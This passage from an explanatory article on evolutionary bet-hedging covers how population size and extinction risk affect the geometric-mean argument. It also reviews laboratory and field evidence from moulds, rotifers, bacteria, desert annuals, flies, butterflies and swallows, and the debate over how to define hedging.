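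The pattern was similar when mutations changed the probability only slightly. It also held with two forms that each thrive in one condition and decline in the other. There, growth was highest when one form made up about 80% of the population, but the safest share was about 50%, and populations had to be much larger before they came close to the growth maximum.

At almost any time, nearly all individuals in the evolving population had the same probability of producing fast offspring. Occasionally a mutant with a different probability took over. The population was therefore uniform in genotype but mixed in phenotype, as the classical theory of hedging predicts, though its proportions differed from the theory's optimum. Only very high mutation rates kept many genotypes present at once.

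The physicists explain the effect of population size with an approximate formula. The share of time that a population spends with genotype s is roughly proportional to

e^(Nμ(s)) / [r(s) + m b(s)],

where N is the maximum population size, μ(s) is the genotype's long-run growth rate, r(s) is its extinction rate, m is the mutation probability and b(s) is the birth rate. The top of the fraction represents competition, and the bottom represents how soon the genotype is lost, through extinction or replacement by a mutant. A growth advantage of 0.01 multiplies the top by 2.7 if N is 100 and by about 22,000 if N is 1,000.

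Extinction risk changes much more slowly with population size N. In a harsh spell the population shrinks exponentially, so the time it takes to die out grows only with the logarithm of its starting size. Because longer spells are exponentially rarer, the extinction rate falls as a power of N. In large populations the growth advantage therefore decides the outcome.

The formula also explains the preference for safety. Whenever a population died out, the physicists started a new one and averaged the strategies over the whole sequence. A cautious genotype counts for more in that average because populations that carry it last longer, which is a form of selection between populations.

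### Competition against survival

Competition within a population can favour a genotype that makes the whole population more likely to go extinct. In *Time-dependent fitness effects can drive bet-hedging populations extinct*, Libby and Ratcliff modelled organisms that switch at random between forms, while disasters strike one form at a time and tend to strike the same form repeatedly. The switching rate that did best in competition was among the worst for survival. A plausible reason is that lineages that rarely produce the form being hit outgrow the rest, so when the disasters change target, few individuals of the newly safe form remain. Selection for competitive success eventually drove the model population extinct.

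Small numbers can also weaken hedging directly. Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024), in *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, found that a hedging genotype can be at a disadvantage in small populations and at an advantage in larger ones. Their calculations show this reversal for realistic values in two species, an annual poppy whose seeds germinate at different times and a *Salmonella* bacterium, some of whose cells survive antibiotics. Okabe and colleagues put the switch at about 100 individuals when the geometric means differ by about 0.01.

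This result and the finding that small populations evolve safer strategies can both hold because they concern different dangers. In a small population, one genotype can replace the other within a few years, before rare disasters have had their effect, which helps the genotype with the higher arithmetic mean fitness. If the whole population can die out, safer genotypes gain because their populations last longer. Selection may then favour less hedging within each small population and more hedging among the populations that remain.

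A mutant that does worse than the residents on average may benefit from taking more risk. Calvo, Muñoz and Galla (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, calculated the chance that a single mutant takes over a finite population. Some such mutants improved this chance by specialising in the favourable condition, especially when conditions changed slowly enough for them to take over during one good spell.

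Small populations can also benefit from hedging in constant conditions. According to *Bet-hedging against Demographic Fluctuations* (2017), chance births and deaths alone can create a trade-off between growth and survival that favours a mixture of forms.

### The case for the geometric mean

The geometric mean predicts the outcome of competition between large lineages over long periods. It does not measure how likely a small lineage is to survive. In the rainfall example, the hedging genotype beats the wet specialist, but slowly. If both start with the same large population, the chance that the hedging genotype is ahead rises over time.

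| Years | Chance that the hedging genotype is ahead |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 500 | 99.5% |

Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, defend the geometric mean over short periods too. They treat two lineages as players in a game. The lineages start at random sizes with the same average and experience the same weather, and the larger one after a set number of generations wins. The strategy with the highest geometric mean is the only one that is a best reply to itself, however many generations the game lasts.

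The random starting sizes are necessary because a rival could otherwise win often by tiny margins. If Kelly's gambler stakes 20% of his capital on one bet and a rival with the same capital and the same tip stakes 21%, the rival ends up ahead whenever the tip is right, which is 60% of the time. But the lead is less than 1%, and a small difference in starting capital would cancel it.

An argument that Bell and Cover first made for investors shows why no rival has more than an even chance of finishing ahead of the growth-maximising lineage. Suppose each lineage's starting size is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice the average. If the rival multiplies r times as much as the growth-maximising lineage, its probability of finishing ahead is r/2 when r is at most 1 and 1 − 1/(2r) when r is larger, so it is never more than r/2. In the rainfall example, a rare mutant's yearly fitness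 relative to the best hedging genotype averaged at most 1, and the same holds for any rival of the growth-maximising strategy. If the years are independent, the average of r over any number of years is therefore at most 1, and the rival's chance of winning is at most one half.

Tal and Tran then added extinction by removing any lineage that fell below a minimum size. When the minimum was low enough for extinction to be rare, the same strategy remained the solution. With higher minimums, the solution shifted, split into several or disappeared. They also note that many gamblers consider Kelly's rule too risky and stake only a fraction of what it recommends.

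*The evolutionary advantage of heritable phenotypic heterogeneity* also supports the defence. It models a genotype that switches between two forms. Across a tenfold range of population sizes, the switching rate that gave a new mutant the best chance of taking over a finite population closely matched the ESS for an infinite one.

### Where the two sides agree

Critics and defenders of the geometric mean agree that it is a reliable guide when a population is large enough and lasts long enough, but they differ on how large and how long. Okabe and colleagues still consider it a useful guideline, and in the Madrid simulations large populations converge on the strategy that maximises growth. Both sides also accept that a substantial risk of extinction can change which strategy is best.

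Proulx and Day (2001), in *What can Invasion Analyses Tell us about Evolution under Stochasticity*, show that both growing fastest and avoiding extinction matter. They modelled sedentary organisms that compete for a fixed number of sites and must trade fertility against adult survival. In steady conditions there is one ESS. When survival varies from year to year, the geometric mean predicts a second ESS, which should resist invasion by the first. In a finite population, however, the first ESS can replace the second by chance, and does so more often than the second replaces the first.

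In simulations with 1,000 individuals, most populations reached the original ESS within 10,000 generations wherever they started. With 10,000 individuals, the outcome after that time still depended on the starting point. Such replacements take longer in larger populations, and in large enough ones they may be too slow to matter in evolution.

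## Whether observed diversity is an answer to unpredictable conditions

Hedging theory explains how a genotype that produces several forms can take over when conditions change unpredictably. But finding several forms in one genotype is not enough to show that it is hedging, because genetically identical organisms often differ for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Even so, according to *Evolution of stochastic switching rates in asymmetric fitness landscapes*, biologists generally assume that microbes that switch at random between forms are hedging against future change.

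### Other reasons for variety within a genotype

Small accidents of growth, called developmental noise, make genetically identical animals differ even when they grow up together. Selection may leave these differences in place because they hardly affect fitness, or because more precise development would take more resources.

Offspring may also differ because they are responding to cues the biologist has not noticed. Two seeds from the same plant may have ripened in different weather, or a mother may have had less food when she produced one of her eggs. Each offspring then takes the form that suits its circumstances, or the form that poor circumstances force on it.

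Rare forms may also do better than common ones. Gianella, Bradford and Guzzon (2021), in *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms*, report that predators eat a larger share of common types of seed than of rare ones. Suppose predators eat a fraction of each type equal to half that type's proportion of all the seeds. They eat half the seeds if all are alike, but only a quarter of each type if two types are equally common. A plant that produces both types would then do better than its uniform neighbours even if the weather never changed.

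The explanations make different predictions about what happens when a biologist removes the variation in conditions.

| Why one genotype has several forms | Offspring reared in identical conditions | After many generations of steady conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedging | still vary | vary less |
| Developmental noise | still vary | vary about as much |
| Response to cues | become alike | are alike while the cues stay the same |
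| Rare forms do better | still vary | still vary |

Rearing offspring in identical conditions can therefore rule out cues as the cause of the diversity, but only a change in conditions over many generations can distinguish hedging from the other two explanations. More than one can apply to the same organism.

### Simons's grades of evidence

In 2011 the biologist Andrew Simons, of Carleton University in Canada, reviewed the evidence for hedging and sorted it into six grades. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, which applies the scheme to fruit flies, lists them from weakest to strongest:

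1. A description of a trait that might be hedging.
2. Measurements showing that the relevant conditions vary.
3. Evidence that genotypes differ in how variable they are, or a genetic mechanism that produces the variability.
4. Evidence that the different forms differ in fitness.
5. Experiments showing that the trait raises geometric mean fitness when conditions fluctuate.
6. A match between the amount of diversity and the amount that theory predicts for those fluctuations.

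The evidence from the flies reaches the third grade. Individual flies differ in how strongly light attracts them, and the amount of this variation differs between strains from Finland and Kenya, even after breeding in the laboratory. Light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland than in Kenya. The researchers could only speculate about whether a fly's attraction to light affects its fitness.

*Evolutionary bet-hedging reconsidered* (Yasui, 2022) reports that only 12 of the 103 studies Simons examined gave strong evidence of hedging based on geometric mean fitness. The other 91 may also have involved hedging, since researchers can leave a true explanation untested. The proportion also doesn't show how much of the diversity in nature is hedging, because biologists look for hedging where they expect to find it.

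The higher grades are hard to reach because the advantage of hedging shows only over many generations. In the rainfall example, the hedging genotype does 1.29 times as well as the wet specialist in a dry year and 0.815 times as well in a wet one. The logarithms of these ratios average 0.026, but each year's value is 0.231 above or below that average. A biologist who only counted both genotypes would need about 300 years of records before the average was two standard errors above zero.

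Measuring each genotype's fitness in a dry year and a wet year and combining the results would not avoid the problem. The hedging genotype beats the wet specialist only if more than 44% of years are dry, and a century of weather records in which half the years were dry would not be enough to reliably rule out a true frequency of 44%.

The test is much quicker if bad years are catastrophic, or if the organism breeds fast enough for an experimenter to run many "years" in a few months. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from small organisms in laboratories.

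### Spores and eggs under controlled uncertainty

A strong test is to vary the unpredictability and see whether the degree of diversity changes with it. Graham, Smith and Simons (2014) did this with a mould in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*. Some of the mould's sexual spores germinate at once and others stay dormant, like the seeds in Cohen's model.

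Rearranging Cohen's formula gives the best share of seeds to keep dormant, where p is again the probability of a good year, s the survival of dormant seeds and Y a seedling's yield in a good year:

1 − G = (1 − p) × Y/(Y − s).

For given values of Y and s, dormancy should therefore rise in proportion to the frequency of bad years, 1 − p, until all the seeds are dormant. If selection instead favoured the highest arithmetic mean, the mould should have evolved no dormancy whenever the probability of a bad year was below one half.

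Graham and his colleagues let 88 samples from 12 genetic lineages evolve separately under five regimes that differed in how often unpredictable bad years came. The share of dormant spores ended up proportional to the frequency of bad years. It rose in lineages that started with too little dormancy and fell in those that started with too much.

Dormancy fell as well as rose, so a laboratory routine that favoured dormant spores in every regime would not explain the result. Developmental noise would not adjust to the frequency of bad years, and the spores had no cue to use because the bad years were unpredictable. The experiment comes close to Simons's sixth grade of evidence, at least for a trait and an environment chosen to fit the model.

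Rotifers, which are microscopic pond animals, have to hedge both when they reproduce sexually and when their eggs hatch. They multiply by cloning while the pond lasts, and then reproduce sexually to make eggs that can survive until the next season. A population that switches to sex late can grow for longer, but it will leave no eggs if the pond dries up early. If all the eggs hatch at the first opportunity, a single failed season can destroy them all. *Experimental evolution of bet hedging in rotifer diapause traits* (2017) tested both traits by keeping laboratory populations of the rotifer *Brachionus plicatilis* under a predictable or an unpredictable regime for eight cycles.

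In *Rotifers hedge their bets against environmental unpredictability* (Oikos), populations under the unpredictable regime began sexual reproduction earlier, and a smaller share of their eggs hatched. Earlier sex is conservative hedging, because it accepts a smaller population in exchange for a safe supply of eggs, while delayed hatching is diversified hedging.

With only two regimes, the experiment can show that the traits respond to unpredictability, but not that they respond by the right amount. Wild rotifers only partly matched the laboratory result. They were more inclined to reproduce sexually in ponds that satellite images showed to be less predictable, but the share of eggs that hatched was unrelated to the pond's predictability.

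### Microbes that switch at random

Random switching between forms should be fast where conditions change often and slow where they change rarely. In 2008, three biologists tested this by engineering baker's yeast to switch at random between two states, each faster-growing than the other in one of two environments. They compared a fast-switching population with a slow-switching one. The fast switchers grew more when the environment changed often, and the slow switchers grew more when it changed rarely.

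This confirms the theory's logic in living cells, but the biologists had built the two states and their advantages themselves. The result does not show whether wild yeast switches at the best rate for its surroundings.

Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009, *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*) watched random switching evolve from scratch. They took twelve lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* through 16 rounds of growth, alternating between still and shaken tubes. Each round ended when a colony appeared that looked different from its immediate ancestor and passed the difference on. They then started the next round with cells from a single colony of the new type and discarded everything else.

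In most lines, each new colony type came from a new mutation. In two of the twelve, a genotype evolved whose cells switched at random between having a capsule (an outer coat of sugars) and having none. It produced both opaque and translucent colonies, so a new type was always available without further mutation. Both switching genotypes lasted through the remaining seven rounds of the experiment. None of the control lines, which the researchers always restarted from colonies of the ancestral type, evolved switching.

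To check that the switching caused this persistence, Beaumont and colleagues put one of the two genotypes through the regime again but ignored the variants its switching produced. New mutants drove it extinct every time.

The evolution of switching depended heavily on earlier mutations. The switching genotype differed from the original ancestor by nine mutations. The last one, in a gene called *carB*, caused switching when the researchers inserted it into the immediate ancestor, and undoing it stopped the switching. It also caused switching in the original ancestor, but it sped up growth in the immediate ancestor and not in the original one. Switching first became common because of this faster growth, and it lasted because it allowed the genotype to survive each later round. When the researchers replayed one round many times, switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts from the immediate ancestor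 and in none of 138 from the original one.

Two features of the design limit what the experiment shows about uncertainty like that of the weather. First, the researchers always eliminated the common type, so change was certain and being rare was itself an advantage. Beaumont and colleagues compare this to an immune system attacking invading microbes, which makes the experiment more like a contest between parasites and hosts than a drought. Second, restarting from a single colony removed the usual disadvantage of hedging. In an ordinary culture, switching cells keep producing offspring of the wrong type, and faster-growing bacteria that did not switch would have eliminated them, as the researchers point out.

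According to *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant*, biologists broadly agree on several things that an experiment must show to demonstrate bet hedging in microbes. The cells must be genetically identical, their lineages must switch back and forth between forms, and conditions must change unpredictably enough that a sensor would not be worth maintaining. The *Pseudomonas* strain meets the first two criteria, since populations regrown from single cells produced both kinds of cell again. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga*, found a similar reversible split between mobile and immobile cells in genetically identical populations of the alga *Haematococcus pluvialis*.

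### Dormant seeds in the field

The winter annuals of the Sonoran Desert are the best-known case outside the laboratory. Some of their seeds do not germinate in the first year, even if it is wet. In 2007 the ecologist Lawrence Venable compared species using more than twenty years of field records. A smaller share of seeds germinated in species whose reproductive success varied more from year to year, as hedging theory predicts.

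In 2014, Jennifer Gremer and Venable used the field records to estimate the best share for each species. Their predictions came closer to the observed shares when the model included competition among seedlings. Crowding reduces what a seedling can gain in a good year, which favors dormancy. The comparison across species is strong evidence because it ties the amount of dormancy to the amount of risk. But species also differ in seed size, growth and much else, which could affect both dormancy and risk.

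A comparable test on another annual plant gave much less support to hedging. It combined 15 years of population records with three years of germination experiments in the field. Delayed germination raised long-term fitness in only 7 of 20 populations, and populations that faced more risk did not germinate fewer seeds. According to the model, the best share of seeds to germinate was two to five times the observed share, so far more seeds stayed dormant than hedging could explain. The model left out crowding, which would lower the best share, but something else seems to keep many seeds dormant.

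A long-lived plant, such as a tree or shrub, can reproduce again if it survives a bad year, so classical theory predicts little benefit from spreading risk among its seeds. But *Seasonality and competition select for variable germination behavior in perennials* (ten Brink, Haaland and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of the flora of the south-eastern United States in which annuals were not detectably more likely than perennials to produce distinct kinds of seed.

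In one model, perennials live in a climate with a dry season and a wet one. Early seeds sprout during chance rains in the dry season. If the rains continue, these seedlings get a head start on the others, but if the rains stop, the seedlings die. Late seeds wait for the wet season. A plant does best by producing both kinds if the head start increases faster and faster with extra rain, within limits. If the increase does not accelerate, all seeds should be late, and if it accelerates too much, all should be early.

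In this model, adult survival affects how strongly selection favours the best mixture, because longer-lived adults leave fewer places for seedlings to compete for, but it does not change the mixture itself. In a second, more detailed simulation, plants spread their germination dates less when adults died sooner, the reverse of what classical hedging theory predicts. Ten Brink and colleagues attribute this to weaker competition among seedlings, so in their model the range of dates depends on crowding as well as on the weather.

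Crops face more predictable conditions than their wild ancestors did. Farmers prepare the ground and sow every year, so a seed that delays germination misses its chance. According to Gianella and colleagues, domestication has selected against hedging and in favour of rapid, uniform germination. This is what we would expect if uncertainty had maintained the variation in the wild ancestors. But farmers also preferred an even crop, which would have had the same effect whatever had maintained the variation.

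### Flies, butterflies and swallows

Fruit flies that grow up in the same conditions differ in where they prefer to rest. In *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015) put single flies from Massachusetts into half-lit, half-shaded tubes, disturbed them every ten minutes and noted where they settled. Over 24 trials, some flies kept choosing the light and others the shade, more consistently than expected by chance. Flies in a temperature gradient varied in a similar way.

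The researchers then used real weather data to model fly development and survival under two strategies. Under hedging, each fly gets a random preference from the range they had measured. Under what they call adaptive tracking, each fly inherits its mother's preference, so selection can shift the population's average. Hedging generally did better. Under tracking, cool spring weather favours warmth-seeking flies over several generations, and their descendants then suffer in the summer heat. Tracking did better in seasons that were warm or cold throughout, and the model predicts that climate change will make tracking the better strategy in about a hundred years.

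The model implies that a fly's preference should not be heritable, and breeding experiments confirmed this. The result counts against tracking, but developmental noise would also produce non-heritable preferences. Showing that selection favoured the variation would require comparing the hedging flies with a genotype whose members all shared the best single preference. Kain and colleagues compared only hedging and tracking.

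At the end of the tropical wet season in Australia, large numbers of grass yellow butterfly caterpillars are stranded on plants they have stripped bare. A caterpillar can pupate at once and become a small adult, or wait for new leaves that late rain might bring. Macquarie University's *Butterflies hedge their bets when times get tough* describes experiments in which Darrell Kemp bred nearly 1,000 of the insects in the laboratory. Some pupated at the first opportunity, while others waited up to 15 more days without enough food. How long they waited depended on their genetic lineage.

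Kemp interprets the finding as hedging and says that no single strategy can come to dominate, as in rock–paper–scissors. But differences between lineages are evidence of a genetically mixed population, not of one genotype whose offspring vary. Unpredictable rain that fell on all the caterpillars alike would not preserve several lineages without something else, such as sexual inheritance, differences between places or an advantage for rare types. An experiment on how long caterpillars wait can't distinguish between these possibilities.

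The longest of the animal studies found no hedging. Gossieaux, Leclerc and colleagues (2019), in *Offspring mass variation in tree swallows*, weighed the chicks in 1,215 broods of 870 females in southern Quebec between 2007 and 2014. Chicks in one nest often differ greatly in mass two days after the first hatching. If this variation were a hedge, heavy chicks would survive hard years and light chicks would add to the total in good years, so females with more varied broods should do better over time.

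More varied broods were not associated with steadier success from year to year or with more young overall. In large broods, more chicks survived to leave the nest when they were similar in mass. Differences between females explained only about 11% of the variation in how varied their broods were, which leaves little for selection to act on. Large broods were more uneven where conditions were poor, which looks more like the result of a mother running short of food than a strategy.

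Swallows are unlikely to hedge, however. Between 30% and 60% of adults survive from one year to the next, and a female's young from different years add up, so a poor year does not wipe out the gains from a good one. The researchers calculated a geometric mean over each female's breeding seasons, but in the theory the geometric mean applies to a genotype's growth over the years.

Other animal studies also give little support to the idea that diversity is an answer to unpredictable conditions. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* found no sign that annual killifish embryos develop at more varied rates where conditions are less predictable. Simulations based on the measured survival of Atlantic salmon from eggs of different sizes found that laying a mixture of sizes benefits females only in extremely variable conditions, and only in organisms that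 live for a single year.

### Must hedging lower the average?

Whether a case counts as hedging also depends on the definition. Under the strict definition, which Gianella and colleagues use, a hedging genotype has a lower arithmetic mean fitness, but its fitness varies less from year to year. Biologists have not always required a lower mean. In 1974 the geneticist Montgomery Slatkin wrote about alleles with the same average number of offspring but a smaller variance. Seger and Brockmann included the requirement in a 1987 definition, and most later authors repeat it.

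Yasui, an entomologist at Kagawa University in Japan, wants to drop the requirement of a lower arithmetic mean. He objects that reviewers ask experimenters to show one, and that the result can depend on tiny differences. He compares a variable genotype with two versions of a steady one over three generations.

| Offspring per individual | Variable genotype | Steady genotype, version 1 | Steady genotype, version 2 |
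| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Generation 2 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Generation 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Arithmetic mean | 8.67 | 8.33 | 9.00 |
| Geometric mean | 5.31 | 8.28 | 9.00 |

Version 1 is a hedger under the strict definition because its arithmetic mean is lower than the variable genotype's. Version 2 is not a hedger, although it is steadier than version 1 and differs from it only by leaving two more offspring in one generation.

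He also argues that hedging can lower the average number of young without the reduction being visible, because hedgers in good condition may still leave more young than other animals in poor condition. In his experiments with field crickets, females that mated with several males, and so spread the risk of a bad mate, had a higher average in some generations than females with one mate. They also had the higher geometric mean, and he counts this as hedging.

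A defender of the strict definition can reply that a higher average is enough to explain the crickets' behaviour, as it is for the frogs that spawn in several nests. The definition requires a cost because a trait that lowers the average would lose if only the average mattered, so its success must come from reduced variance.

The strict test has a practical weakness because its result depends on which genotype the hedger is compared with. In the rainfall example, the hedging genotype passes against the wet specialist but not against the dry one. The right comparison is with the genotype that has the highest arithmetic mean, but hedgers may have eliminated it long ago. Field biologists then can't measure how much lower the hedgers' arithmetic mean is, unless they can breed or engineer the missing genotype.

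Yasui proposes calling any strategy hedging if it raises a genotype's geometric mean fitness and so protects it from extinction in unpredictable conditions. The definition would include parents that breed over several seasons, and genotypes in which each mother produces one form but different mothers produce different forms. Defined this way, he expects hedging to be "a universal law of biology". He also argues that conditions that vary between individuals promote hedging, because a large population of specialists then has a steady average fitness. Starrfelt and Kokko, like most theorists, conclude the opposite from the same arithmetic, because specialists whose average is already steady have little to gain from hedging.

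When the whole population shares the same conditions, selection favours higher geometric mean fitness, whatever the trait. Under the broad definition, a deeper root that saves a plant in droughts and does no harm in wet years would therefore count as hedging, even though every plant would have the same root. Calling a trait hedging in this sense does not explain why one genotype produces several forms.

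Yasui expects biologists to find hedging more common than they had thought once the definition no longer requires a loss of average fitness. The change would add cases like his crickets, in which geometric mean fitness was higher and average fitness was not lower. The *Pseudomonas* strains would also qualify easily, even though the experiment's design kept their average fitness from falling. But his definition still depends on the geometric mean, so it would not help identify hedging in the many studies that never measured fitness over several generations.

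The number of species counted as hedging depends much more on the standard of evidence than on the definition. Gianella and colleagues use the strict definition and still credit hundreds of flowering plant species with hedging, mainly because their seeds or fruits come in several forms. Under Simons's scheme, two kinds of seed put a plant only at the first grade of evidence.
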